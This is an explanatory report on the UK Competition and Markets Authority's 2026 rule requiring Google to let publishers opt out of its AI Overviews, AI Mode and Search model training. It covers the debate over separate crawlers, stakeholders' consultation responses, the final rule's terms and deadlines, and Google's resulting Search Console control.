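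Guardian Media Group said an extra crawler would add only a minimal cost to its own site. The CMA replied that small costs per site add up across Google's index. Both claims can be true because the index contains hundreds of billions of pages. On the CMA's figures, a newspaper with 100,000 pages would pay less than £50 a year, or somewhat more if crawlers visited it unusually often. The total cost covers websites worldwide, but the CMA's estimates of the rule's benefits covered only the UK.

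The CMA's evidence suggests that separate crawlers would not reduce total crawling, although Cloudflare and DMG Media thought they might, because many sites would block the AI crawler. Googlebot's crawling in November 2024 and July 2025 was broadly in line with its level before Google introduced AI Overviews at scale, so the overviews had apparently added little crawling for sites to avoid. A site that blocked the AI crawler would therefore probably have about the same load as now. A site that allowed both crawlers would have to send some pages twice, whereas Google can now use one copy for both search and AI.

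The electricity estimate is much less reliable, and the CMA called its method "highly illustrative". The CMA converted the emissions of Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects copies of web pages, into about 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. It then multiplied this by roughly 15,000 to represent Google's extra crawling and applied UK commercial electricity prices.

Several publishers found Google's estimate hard to believe, because it already runs many crawlers. DMG Media counted 24, including programs that fetch a page only when a user asks for it. But most of them crawl far less than Googlebot, which accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025. Google's image crawler accounted for 3.3% and all its others for 4.3%, according to figures the CMA cited. OpenAI is again the better comparison, since it can afford to crawl on a large scale without Google's search profits,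 but that doesn't mean a second crawler would cost Google less than a setting.

The News/Media Alliance argued that Google could easily pay the £150 million, comparing it with Google's 2025 revenue of more than $400 billion, of which it is about 0.05%. But Google's ability to pay has little bearing on the CMA's proportionality test, which favours the less onerous of two equally effective rules.

DMG Media contrasted the £150 million with £3.5 million a year for the CMA's proposal. But the smaller figure leaves out the cost of the opt-out control, which the CMA expected to be material, though substantially lower than the cost of separate crawlers.

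The advocates therefore had to show that separation would work better than a setting, or that Google could separate its crawling without fetching pages twice. The News/Media Alliance also argued the second point, suggesting that Google could keep one Googlebot and have it declare its purpose in the user agent. Cloudflare also said that separation would mainly require different user agents. If Google could use one copy for every purpose a site allowed, it would avoid much of the duplication. But misuse would be harder to rule out, because permitted and forbidden uses would depend on the same stored pages.

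### Could a publisher tell whether Google had obeyed?

In the Eastmere example, the firewall blocked the AI crawler at 9.20, but Google already had the article because its search crawler had collected it at 9.12. Google could pass that copy to the models behind AI answers without visiting the *Courier* again. The log proves that the AI crawler didn't get the article from the newspaper's server, but Google's AI could still have received it.

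DMG Media argued that the problem of Google recombining data "would not arise in the same way", because the AI crawler would never have collected pages that publishers had withheld. This overlooks the fact that Google would still have copies of those pages for search. The News/Media Alliance was more cautious, accepting that trust would remain an issue with separate crawlers and asking for a strict ban on combining the data they collected.

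The CMA did not accept that separate crawlers would prevent misuse better than controls would, because someone would have to monitor what Google did with pages inside its own systems under either remedy. It also decided that publishers could make a meaningful choice without the extra log data from separate crawlers, and that effective controls would achieve its aim without the third-party tools and marketplaces that separation might support. It called the two remedies equally effective in January and "comparably effective" in June, and both times it chose controls, the cheaper remedy.

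The CMA was right that separation would not remove the need for monitoring, but it could make monitoring easier. If Google kept two indexes, an auditor could check that no AI product had permission to read the one for search. With an opt-out setting, AI products can use the same index as Search but must skip the pages that publishers have withheld, so the auditor has to check that this filter works across many pages and features. Separation is only easier to audit if Google keeps two indexes, which is the expensive version. If Google put everything into one index and changed only the crawler's name, the auditor would still have to check a filter.

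Cooper and Arnao took no side on separate crawlers, but their submission helps test the case for them. They advised the CMA to base controls, as far as possible, on outcomes that publishers can observe, such as whether Google links to a page or quotes its text word for word. They described training, fine-tuning and grounding as black boxes, and thought publishers could trust controls over these uses only with far more detailed oversight than existing systems provide.

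A crawler log only partly meets this standard. It would show a publisher one way pages enter Google's AI systems, which a setting doesn't, but not what those systems do with the pages.

Separate crawlers would also depend on the definitions that Cooper and Arnao found unclear, because Google wouldn't know which crawler to send until someone settled them. They asked whether a page fetched for grounding would still be covered if Google stored it and reused it for later queries. They also noted that some newer techniques combine looking up documents with adjusting a model's parameters.

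The *Courier*'s editor can at least test the results under either system. Once Google has had time to apply the opt-out, she can search for the bridge contract several times. If an AI Overview links to her article, the opt-out has failed. If the overview has no link but gives a contract price that only the *Courier* has published, she has good reason to suspect a failure, though another site may have copied the figure.

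Finding no sign of the article in an AI answer is weaker evidence, because Google's answers vary from one search to the next. No number of searches can establish that Google hasn't trained a model on the article. OpenAttribution's *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes open-source tools for measuring how content contributes to AI answers, but they are at an early stage.

An independent auditor could run such tests on a much larger scale and also inspect Google's systems. Cloudflare wanted regular audits with random on-site inspections if the CMA decided not to require separate crawlers. It also urged the CMA to commit to requiring them quickly if the settings didn't work. Guardian Media Group, which thought the CMA unlikely to change its mind, offered its own arguments for use if the rule failed.

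The CMA first proposed an independent audit, which Google called inefficient and disproportionate. In June the CMA dropped the requirement, saying that Google's implementation plan and regular compliance reports made it unnecessary. The CMA can still commission an outside expert if it has concerns, but the audit was the only guaranteed outside check on Google's internal systems. Dropping it weakened the CMA's answer to the publishers, because the CMA had rejected separate crawlers partly on the grounds that those systems would need monitoring anyway.

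## How did publishers, search specialists and critics of regulation react?

Publishers' associations welcomed the CMA's proposal and asked for a tougher one. Search specialists were divided over whether they would use an opt-out. A technology trade association and a research centre sceptical of regulation argued that the rule would restrict Google but not its AI rivals. Most of the detailed arguments are in responses to the consultation, and the CMA replied to them in its final decision in June.

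### What publishers wanted to change

The News Media Association's members publish around 900 British titles, from the *Guardian* to the *Monmouthshire Beacon*. Tobitt reported that its chief executive, Owen Meredith, strongly welcomed the proposal on 28 January but doubted it would be enough without separate crawlers.

In its consultation response, the News Media Association objected to the exception for legally obtained copies in open datasets. It wanted Google to delete withheld articles from any such dataset before using it. The CMA refused, because anyone can use open datasets and the rule concerns pages that Google itself crawls. Google can therefore use the same datasets as its rivals, but publishers can't fully withdraw articles that somebody else has already copied.

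The association also raised a contractual problem, because many publishers buy articles and photographs from freelancers and agencies on terms that limit reuse. If the *Eastmere Courier* has licensed an agency's photograph of the bridge for its own website only, a broad permission for AI use could put the newspaper in breach. The association warned that publishers without precise controls might block everything to be safe, so it wanted separate choices for grounding, training and fine-tuning. The CMA thought that so many choices within Search could make the controls too complicated, but it kept the opt-out for single pages, which would let the *Courier* withhold the page with the photograph.

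The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), which represents magazine and specialist publishers, called the opt-out "an essential safeguard". In the PPA's *CMA publishes Conduct Requirements for Google*, its chief executive, Sajeeda Merali, asked for proof that sites using it would keep stable indexing and unchanged rankings, with no fall in the number or quality of visits. That standard is hard to apply because rankings and traffic change all the time for other reasons.

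The European Publishers Council, whose members include leading European news companies, wanted a more practical test than the draft's, which banned Google only from deliberately lowering a site's ranking. Outsiders can hardly prove intent. The council suggested that Google supply data comparing the rankings of sites that opted out with those of sites that stayed in. If the sites that opted out did systematically worse, the CMA would presume that Google had broken the rule unless Google showed otherwise.

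A simple comparison could mislead, since newspapers with paying subscribers may be more likely to opt out than online shops. Comparing each site's ranking before and after it opted out would remove much of that problem. The CMA chose to rely on Google's compliance reports and its own powers to demand evidence instead of adopting the test. It also added a provision against retaliation, such as lowering a site's ranking in other countries.

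Publishers also wanted the changes sooner. The News Media Association wanted Google to comply within three months, instead of the six the CMA proposed, because Google could adapt systems it already had. The European Publishers Council warned that later payments could not replace the readers and reputation a publisher had lost in the meantime. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and justice, had complained to the CMA the previous summer and urged it to move faster. The CMA kept its six-month deadline for most of the rule.

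### Opt-out or opt-in?

An opt-out lets Google use a page in AI answers unless the publisher refuses, while an opt-in requires the publisher to agree first. The difference matters most for publishers who do nothing. If the *Courier*'s editor never opens Search Console, Google can go on using her bridge stories under an opt-out but would have to leave them out under an opt-in.

DMG Media made the fullest case for an opt-in. It suggested that Google show publishers a consent banner when they open Search Console, and assume they refuse until they accept. Publishers would then never give permission by accident, and DMG Media thought this would strengthen their position in negotiations. It compared the idea with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which websites ask readers for consent to use personal data. According to the CMA, the Movement for an Open Web, the Music Publishers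 Association and an anonymous respondent also wanted an opt-in.

Corint Media, which manages rights for German media companies, and the Movement for an Open Web told the CMA that publishers had let Google crawl their pages only so that it could display and link to them in search results. On this view, allowing Googlebot for twenty years does not mean a newspaper has agreed to let Google use its pages in AI answers.

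The News Media Association warned that small local newspapers may not know that a control exists, or may lack the skills to use it. If only a few publishers opt out, they have little leverage, because Google can replace their pages with other people's. The association's response proposed a "Publisher Choice Tool" in Search Console, with prominent and repeated reminders, rather than a general opt-in. It wanted Google to seek permission in advance only before passing publishers' content to other companies. Meredith had gone further in a letter to a House of Lords committee, which Tobitt quoted, saying that Google should need "informed consent" before crawling a site for AI search.

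The association's tool is probably the better compromise. A strict opt-in would remove every site whose owner never responds, including abandoned hobby pages and small charities that might welcome a link. AI answers would lose useful sources, and many of those owners would not have objected. Reminders would reach much of the group DMG Media was worried about, although they would miss owners who have never signed up for Search Console. The comparison with the GDPR is also loose, because that law protects personal data, whereas publishers are mostly deciding about articles they chose to publish.

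An opt-in might not improve publishers' bargaining position as much as DMG Media hoped. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that the EU's 2019 copyright directive had given press publishers a right to refuse or to demand a fee, but that Google's stronger position had undermined it. A newspaper that feels it has to stay in AI Overviews may also feel it has to opt in. Davies and Cohen wanted compulsory licensing instead.

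The CMA responded to the demand for an opt-in together with several arguments about copyright. It said the controls were a standalone requirement and would be effective without further changes on this point. It did not explain why publishers that do not opt out should be treated as having given permission.

### Was this a matter for copyright law?

While the CMA was consulting, the UK government was reviewing how copyright should apply to AI. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology and communications firms, describes the government's aim in its *Response to Consultation* as balancing more control for the owners of creative work against more legal freedom to train AI in the UK.

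Copyright law determines whether a company needs permission to copy a work, and it applies the same way to a start-up as to Google. The CMA was asking whether Google's power in search leaves publishers free to refuse the use of their work. Even if copyright law allowed every AI company to use the *Courier*'s article without permission, the CMA's rule would still require Google to let the newspaper withhold it.

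Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026) objected in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that a special rule for Google would create two tiers of rights and obligations. Their centre applies economics to competition policy and is generally wary of intervention. They argued that if copyright law permits grounding, Google should be able to do it on the same terms as everyone else, and that if the law forbids it, the courts should stop every company that does it.

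CCIA raised more practical objections. It said Google might have to run two overlapping systems if the government later chose a different kind of opt-out. It also feared that publishers would go "forum shopping" by bringing the CMA demands that ministers would have weighed against other interests.

The News Media Association also saw this overlap but drew the opposite conclusion. It considered its members' work already protected by copyright, but said that publishers could not enforce their rights against Google in practice. It said controls would be a "necessary backstop" until the government fixed this.

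The CMA replied that its rule addressed problems caused by Google's power in search, and that the government's work was separate and still going on. It promised to review the rule if the two produced inconsistent outcomes. The reply is a good answer to Auer and Oliveira Neto, because a publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers and still keep the readers Google sends it, but it could not block Googlebot without losing those readers, whatever copyright law allowed. CCIA's worry about duplicate systems is harder to dismiss, since nobody knew what the government would decide.

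### Would the rule single out Google?

The rule could bind only Google, because no other firm had strategic market status in search. Auer and Oliveira Neto argued that this would distort competition in AI. They said that if many publishers opted out, AI Overviews would have gaps, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could keep using the same pages. They also doubted that Google's index gave it much of an advantage, because companies without one had built leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Google complained that parts of the rule could put it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals".

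CCIA, which also opposed the rule, said that AI companies already honour opt-outs voluntarily, partly because models train on so much text that losing some of it makes little difference. If so, the rule would mostly require Google to do what its rivals do by choice, and the imbalance between them would be smaller. But the European Publishers Council cited figures suggesting that 30% of AI bots' visits went against a site's robots.txt instructions. The figures came from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers.

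Google would face legal duties, and possibly fines, that its rivals would not. But publishers could already refuse to let those rivals use their content without losing search traffic, so the extra duties offset an advantage Google already had.

The CMA accepted one part of the complaint but kept the opt-out. It had wanted Google to publish measures of how accurate its AI answers were, but dropped this in June because readers could not compare Google with companies that did not have to publish such measures. It also allowed Google to leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its business.

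### The risk to innovation

Auer and Oliveira Neto based their case on "error costs", the harm done when a regulator bans something useful or fails to stop something harmful. They argued that mistaken bans do more lasting damage in fast-moving markets, because new competitors can weaken a monopoly that a regulator has overlooked, whereas a company may never return to a product it has abandoned. They cited the economist John Yun's calculation that a technology improving by 30% a year is nearly 14 times better after ten years, but only about nine times better if it improves by 25% a year.

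The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that an opt-out would slow Google down, let alone by five percentage points a year. Search is also an awkward example of a monopoly that corrects itself, given how long Google has dominated it in the UK. Auer and Oliveira Neto cited Auer's own testimony to the US Congress as evidence that similar rules had made Google's European results slower and more fragmented.

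CCIA doubted that AI Overviews and ordinary results would remain separate. It thought Google might one day have to either withhold the whole product from the UK or offer an older version there, and noted that AI Overviews had reached some European countries late. This risk is real, and it would grow if Google merged the two kinds of result completely.

The CMA's reply dealt mainly with the cost of building the controls. The CMA also chose not to tell Google exactly how to display its sources, to avoid hindering new designs. It did not estimate what British users might lose if Google delayed a feature.

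CCIA also complained that a UK rule could restrict a model that Google had trained abroad, under American law. The News Media Association feared instead that Google would keep using British journalism in AI answers shown to Americans. The CMA's compromise protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only where Google uses their content in answers shown to people in the UK.

### Would anyone use the control?

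Search specialists had few details to assess because Google had not described a control. Barry Schwartz, who runs a web consulting firm and has long written about search, was pleased that site owners might get more say. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Exploring Ways To Allow Sites To Opt Out Of AI Overviews* (2026), he added that Google had previously considered several options and chosen "the least helpful" one. Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal thought Google's wording was cautious but expected regulatory pressure to eventually lead to some form of control.

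On 28 January Schwartz asked his followers on X whether they would block Google from using their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2026) gives the results from just over 350 responses:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, I'd block Google | 33.2% |
| No, I wouldn't block | 41.9% |
| I am not sure yet | 24.9% |

About 44% of those who had decided said they would block Google's AI search features. Schwartz's headline, *1/3rd of publishers say they will block Google Search AI-generative features*, calls the respondents publishers, but he wrote in the article that he had asked the SEO community, meaning people who work on search engine optimisation. Respondents chose whether to answer, and a consultant with no website counted as much as a national newspaper. The poll is a fair sign that opinion was unsettled among Schwartz's followers, but a poor guide to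 how many sites would opt out. Schwartz thought most people did not yet know whether they would block the features. He expected uptake to depend on how easy the control was to use, and advised site owners to test it when it arrived.

News publishers may be much more willing to block AI than search specialists are. Southern cited a BuzzStream study which found that 79% of top news publishers blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, and 71% blocked crawlers that fetch pages for AI answers. But blocking those crawlers didn't mean giving up links on Google's results page, so the figures don't show what the publishers would do with Google's opt-out control.

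Agencies that sell search optimisation tended to stress the loss of visibility. SEO Sherpa warned in *Google Letting Sites Opt Out of AI Search Is Not a Feature* that opting out "sacrifices AI visibility", and told brands to choose between control and relevance. The trade-off exists, but SEO Sherpa is paid to make clients more visible, and the article offers readers a free website audit.

In March, Google went from "exploring" an opt-out to "developing" one, which was a firmer commitment but still gave search specialists nothing to test. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026) reported the change the day Google announced it, and found many of Google's other suggestions to the CMA predictable.

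According to CCIA, publishers at a CMA workshop on 11 February said that few of them would use the control in the long run, because they wanted to appear in AI Overviews. CCIA opposed the rule, but its account fits what several respondents told the CMA about the prominence of overviews. Tim Cowen, a co-founder of the Movement for an Open Web, told Tobitt's publication that publishers who opted out would only lose the "meagre crumbs of traffic" they still received from AI Overviews.

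The two main critics of the rule disagreed about how many publishers would opt out. Auer and Oliveira Neto feared that so many would leave that AI answers would get worse, while CCIA thought that hardly any would. If CCIA was right, searchers would lose few sources, though Google would still have to build and maintain the control. The CMA still thought that the ability to opt out would strengthen publishers' bargaining position. It said it would monitor how many publishers used the control, and would bring forward work on further measures, including payment, if they still could not get a fair deal.

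### Supporters with doubts

Which?, the UK consumer organisation, supported the rule and agreed that readers would benefit if publishers could afford to invest more. But Which? (2026) found a tension between the CMA's claim that opt-outs would barely affect Google's AI, because its index is so large, and its claim that they would help rival AI assistants compete. It concluded that any improvement in competition was unlikely to be material, though even a small one could be valuable. It also saw no good reason for the CMA to wait 12 months before considering payment.

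The criticism is fair, because if Google can easily replace the pages it loses, its rivals gain little. They would gain more if publishers had enough bargaining power to make Google start paying for content, as its rivals do. In June the CMA repeated that the rule would create a more level playing field, but it no longer insisted on the full 12 months.

Researchers from the SCiDA project took a similar position. In *Response to the CMA Consultation on Proposed Conduct Requirements*, Andriychuk, Podszun and colleagues (2026) agreed with the CMA that publishers had been giving "compelled consent". They also reported roundtable participants' doubts about an opt-out without separate crawlers. A University of Exeter press release, *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”*, presented these doubts as the researchers' own, although their response mostly attributes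 them to the participants. The release also says that the CMA recommended compelled consent, but the researchers had used the phrase for the problem the CMA was trying to solve.

Andriychuk and colleagues recommended deciding in advance how to tell whether the rule was working, and building in a formal review. The CMA responded to such concerns by pointing to its legal duty to keep the rule under review. It listed what it would monitor, including any deals publishers made with Google, but did not say what results would count as failure.

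## What did the final UK rule require, and how did it differ from the proposal?

The final rule requires Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers and out of the training of the models that generate those answers. Google must also give publishers figures on how people use the answers, and credit its sources clearly. The CMA imposed the rule on 3 June 2026 as the first conduct requirement under the 2024 Act. Unlike the January draft, the final rule gives publishers control over training within Search and protects them against retaliation abroad. It does not require an independent audit, and it gives Google more freedom than the draft did over how it credits sources.

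The binding text takes up only about two pages of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. The CMA explains how it interprets that text in a separate document, *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. Google may depart from the notes, so a duty is more secure if it is written into the rule itself.

The CMA chose a rule it could enforce for publishers, even though Google was already building an opt-out by then. It doesn't always insist on a binding rule. In February it had accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on how they review and rank apps, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*.

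| | January draft | June rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning for AI features in Search | Not covered | Publishers can opt out |
| Opt-out for a directory or a single page | In the notes | In the rule |
| Territorial reach | Publishers whose content people in the UK can reach through Google Search | Any publisher, for AI output shown to people in the UK |
| Treatment of sites that opt out | No deliberate downranking, no difference in display | No penalty for opting out, in the UK or abroad |
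| Attribution | "Sufficient", with access to any source that makes a "significant contribution" | Clear and accurate, with a clear way to reach the source |
| Accuracy of AI answers | Google explains its methods and publishes measures | Google explains its methods |
| Scope of each control | General definition plus a list of products | General definition |
| Separate controls or figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Not proposed | Refused |
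| Complaints process for attribution errors | Not proposed | Refused |
| Independent audit at the start | Proposed | Dropped |
| Compliance reports | Every six months | Every six months for a year, then yearly |

### The opt-out controls

The CMA expects Google to comply through two controls. The first is new and covers grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features. It has to work for a directory (a section of a site, such as everything under /sport/) or a single page. The second, Google-Extended, already covers training and grounding outside Search, and now also has to cover the training and fine-tuning of AI models used in Search.

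The CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule to close the loophole publishers had pointed out and to strengthen their negotiating position. It expected the extra cost to be modest because Google-Extended already covered other kinds of training.

Publishers that use the existing setting, Google-Extended, to stop Google from fine-tuning its Search models on their content would also remove that content from the Gemini app's grounded answers. They may therefore lose links in Gemini, because the CMA had declined to split the setting in two.

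There may also be a dispute about which models the rule covers. Google's assurance on fine-tuning covered only models it uses "exclusively" to write AI answers, but the legal definition covers "the models used to generate responses" in AI features, without the word "exclusively". On a plain reading, that includes a model that also helps to rank pages. If Google uses one model for both jobs, it will have to respect the opt-out for that model too, or persuade the CMA to read the definition more narrowly.

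The CMA moved page-level control from the notes into the rule to help sites that could not viably withdraw all their pages. It also required the new control to work "effectively and efficiently". It left open, for discussion with Google, how fast the control should work and how publishers' own software could use it, so publishers will depend on how strictly the CMA interprets "efficiently".

Google must update both controls as its products change. In January, the CMA proposed that Google extend them to new AI services on release. The June notes use the wording "developed and released", because Google will have trained a product's models before releasing it.

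The controls don't apply to models that Google has already trained, so the CMA's press release overstated their scope when it said publishers would have "control over the full range of AI use-cases of their content".

### Which publishers, and which readers?

The rule protects anyone who makes content available on the web, wherever they are, but the duties on controls, information and attribution apply only to AI output that Google shows to people in the UK. If the *Courier* opts out, the rule bars Google from using its bridge story in an overview for a reader in Eastmere, but not for a reader in Boston. Google can rely on the location a person's device reports, so "people in the UK" includes a tourist in London but not an Eastmere resident on holiday in Spain.

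The January draft covered any publisher whose content people in the UK could reach, but did not limit the rule to answers shown in the UK. Google objected that an American newspaper could use the UK rule to control answers shown to Americans. The CMA accepted the point, but it kept foreign publishers in the rule because it wanted all publishers to compete on equal terms. If only British sites could opt out, Google could replace their content with content from foreign sites that had no choice, and those sites might gain the traffic.

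The limit matters more to publishers that earn more of their revenue abroad. The CMA argued that UK publishers earn most of their money from UK users, citing figures that the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas and the Independent earns about a quarter of its revenue in the United States. Those overseas shares are still a large part of each newspaper's business, and the rule leaves them out.

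Training is harder to divide by country, because Google may use one model in many places. The CMA noted that Google-Extended already works worldwide and that Google could choose to apply the new control more widely too. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported the day after the decision that Google would. But the rule does not require Google to keep offering the control in other countries.

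### Penalising an opt-out, or getting round it

Google must not try to stop publishers from using the controls or penalise them for doing so. This duty also applies outside the UK, because the CMA saw a risk that Google might comply in the UK but punish the same publisher elsewhere, for example by pushing the *Courier* down the ordinary search results in Ireland.

The protection became weaker in another respect. Under the January draft, Google could not display a page differently in ordinary results because its publisher had opted out. The January notes extended this to any change in presentation that "could reduce" clicks. The June notes cover only adverse changes intended to treat such pages differently. If Google introduced a larger style of listing that happened to favour sites in its AI features, it could now argue that it had a different purpose. The CMA describes the retaliation clause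 as an addition and doesn't discuss this narrowing.

According to the notes, publishers that opt out should not lose features such as snippets, so ordinary extracts, which the old nosnippet tag removed, should remain.

Under the notes, Google may also try to keep publishers in its AI answers by promoting the benefits of appearing there and by negotiating agreements about whether they use the controls. In July, Tobitt (2026) reported in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that new deals with Google meant publishers could not opt out. Such deals can be fair, since an opt-out has little bargaining value if a publisher can't agree to give it up. But they could defeat the purpose of the rule if many publishers gave up the choice for very little.

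In January, the CMA planned to make Google report contracts that affected publishers' choices. The final list of what Google's reports must contain doesn't mention these contracts, although the CMA says it will monitor deals between Google and publishers.

The final rule still bans Google from getting withheld content from other sources, but the June notes say only that Google may not "knowingly" pay another company to crawl the publisher's site. The rule also keeps the exception for legally obtained open-source datasets. Several publishers, including the Financial Times and DMG Media, complained that the legality of some datasets is disputed. The CMA did not say who should settle such a dispute before Google uses the data.

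The notes don't cover reprints. If a regional news site republishes the *Courier*'s bridge story and hasn't opted out, Googlebot will collect the same words in its normal crawl. That probably isn't an attempt to get round the *Courier*'s choice, because Google would have crawled the regional site anyway. A newspaper that sells its stories to other sites may therefore need to make sure those sites opt out too.

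### What Google has to tell publishers

Under the rule, Google must publish "Explanatory Information" about how it uses pages for training and grounding, and about what each control does. The information must be clear and as user-friendly as possible. Under the notes, it should also cover the main exceptions to each control, and Google should publicise it, keep it up to date and act on publishers' feedback.

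In the January notes, the CMA also asked for a list of the products each control covered. Google said this contradicted the CMA's demand for a definition that didn't depend on particular products. The CMA dropped the list, partly so that Google wouldn't have to update it after every minor change. But the list and the definition would have worked well together. Editors could have checked the list for a quick answer and used the definition for hard cases. Without the list, they have to work out for themselves whether the definition covers a new Google service.

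If Google leaves out commercial information to protect its business, it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA also barred Google from withholding a fact merely because it might lead publishers to opt out or because Google has never disclosed it before. These limits are sensible, given that Google's 2024 slides had recommended "silently" updating its documentation.

The duty to provide figures covers AI features in Search but not the Gemini app. In January, the CMA reasoned that Google faces enough competition outside Search that it would give publishers suitable information without a rule. For Search, the CMA kept the three measures from its January draft: impressions, clicks and the click-through rate. If AI answers show links to the *Courier* 2,000 times and people click 40 times, the click-through rate is 2%.

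In January the CMA left open whether Google should measure click quality itself or just identify the visits. It chose the second option in June, because publishers would trust their own analysis more than a score from Google. The *Courier* could then check whether those 40 visitors read a second article or subscribed.

Publishers asked for much more information, including how often Google crawls their pages and why, which kinds of queries produce AI answers, and whether a visitor is a person or a machine. The CMA refused to add to the January list and kept the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode combined.

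Combined figures can mislead. Suppose people click the *Courier*'s links 3% of the time in AI Overviews and 1% of the time in AI Mode. If three-quarters of its appearances are in AI Overviews, the combined rate is 2.5%. If AI Mode's share grows to three-quarters, the combined rate falls to 1.5%, even though readers are just as likely as before to click in each feature. The editor might wrongly conclude that her headlines had got worse.

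Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* that by 10 November Google had given publishers data on impressions but not clicks. Google had not confirmed whether publishers outside the UK would get click data. The rule covers publishers everywhere, so its wording seems to entitle them to click data for AI answers shown to people in the UK.

### Credit and accuracy

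Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately in its AI features, and give people a clear way to reach that content. The January draft would have required "sufficient" attribution. Many respondents found this too vague and wanted the CMA to require "prominent" attribution or set a minimum standard.

The CMA replaced the word "sufficient", though not with "prominent". It also removed the test under which Google had to give access to any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had argued that it is hard to tell which sources contribute significantly, and that the test might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA agreed that the term was ambiguous and that identifying these sources was technically difficult. For example, an overview about the bridge might draw the reopening date from five pages that all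 give it, with no obvious way to tell which contributed most.

Google also gained more freedom over attribution because the CMA moved some qualifications from the January notes into the rule itself. Under these, attribution should also take account of users' experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. The notes no longer include a request for Google to explain how it makes sources sufficiently prominent, which the CMA considered clear from the new wording. A small link icon might satisfy a duty to provide "a clear means to access" a page, even if few people notice it. The CMA's reluctance to prescribe a design is reasonable, but publishers will find it hard to prove that a particular design breaks the rule.

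Google must explain how it checks the accuracy of its AI answers and what it does about mistakes, but the final rule dropped the proposed requirement to publish the results of those checks. Besides the concern about singling Google out, the CMA said it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of comparable services. That is a weak reason for dropping the requirement, since published results would help outsiders find out whether they are.

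The CMA still considered a complaints process too onerous and expected publishers to withdraw affected pages instead. But Google doesn't have to offer page-level control until March 2027, so until then a newspaper with one misquoted article may have to withdraw a whole directory or put up with the error. Google must still explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution, according to the CMA's one-page August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*.

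### Dates and enforcement

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Google's written compliance plan, and the name of the officer responsible |
| 3 December 2026 | All duties except page-level control |
| 3 January 2027 | First compliance report |
| 3 March 2027 | Page-level control |
| 3 July 2027 | Second compliance report, followed by yearly reports |
| 10 October 2030 | End of the rule, unless the CMA extends or renews Google's designation |

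The ban on penalties was set to start on 3 December, so sites that tried Google's new toggle during the summer did not yet have the rule's protection.

The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google's reports to include data on the use of each control, such as how many publishers use it and on how many pages. The reports must also describe how Google has tested the controls, for example by deliberately trying to make them fail, and what it did about complaints from outsiders. A "Nominated Officer" at Google must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that each report is complete and accurate.

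Google had called the CMA's plans for compliance burdensome and suggested relying on its own internal processes, and it got part of what it wanted. The CMA will see Google's account of its own testing and the methods and results of any audit, but Google doesn't have to commission one. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or an edited version of each report, so publishers may learn how many sites have opted out.

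The January 2027 report will be the first full account of whether Google met the December deadline. It mainly has to show that the controls and information were in place on the first day. The July report will provide evidence of how well they work over time and will be the first to cover page-level control.

If the CMA suspects a breach, it can demand documents, appoint an outside expert or open a formal investigation. Under the 2024 Act, an investigation normally lasts up to six months. Google can defend itself by showing that its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm. If that defence fails, the CMA can order Google to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. On Google's 2025 revenue of more than $400 billion, the maximum would be over $40 billion, although a fine near that size seems very unlikely. Publishers that lose money because of a breach can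 also sue.

The CMA can change the rule if Search develops in ways the rule doesn't cover. On 19 May, two weeks before the decision, Google announced that it would build more AI into Search, including agents, which carry out tasks for people. The CMA says the rule will apply to those changes, but its notes define the services covered as those that produce "a substantial amount of generative output" in response to queries. An agent that compared train times and bought a ticket might read many pages but write very little, so it could be hard to decide whether the rule covers it. The CMA listed growth in the use of agents among the developments that might make the rule less effective.

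### Reactions to the decision

Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, called the rule a "world-first requirement" and said it was crucial for publishers to have enough bargaining power over the use of their content. In *Tender steps in the right direction*, the British Copyright Council, which represents creators, welcomed the decision more cautiously, as a modest beginning. It also said Google would have to show a link that is "easy to spot", though the final wording does not clearly guarantee this.

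In July the debate shifted to whether publishers would use their new right. Tobitt reported a view expressed at a Press Gazette event that it would be a "travesty" if they did not.

The CMA's rule allows Google to offer a single switch for all its AI features in Search. Eilidh Wilson, head of policy at the Professional Publishers Association, complained that publishers had to opt out of all the features, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, "or none of them", Abu-Fadel reported.

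## How does Google's opt-out control work, and who can use it?

Any website owner can now keep a site, or one section of it, out of AI Overviews and AI Mode by changing a setting in Search Console. Google calls the setting the Search generative AI control and has offered it worldwide since 31 August 2026. A change takes a day or two to apply to most pages and doesn't affect the site's ordinary search listing. Owners can't yet use the setting to exclude a single article. It also doesn't stop Google from training AI models on the site, so owners who want to prevent that have to opt out separately.

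### From "exploring" to a worldwide release

Google finished the opt-out control seven months after first hinting at it. On 28 January it said it was "exploring" new controls. In an 18 March post that also covered search ranking and choice screens, it said it was "developing further updates" that would let sites "specifically opt-out" of AI features. This committed Google to building an opt-out, but it still gave no date, design or list of countries.

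On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed its rule, Google began testing a working toggle with some UK site owners and promised a global release afterwards. Google said the toggle would let owners decide whether their sites could "appear in and help ground responses" in the AI features. Eden's January post had been vague about what opting out would mean.

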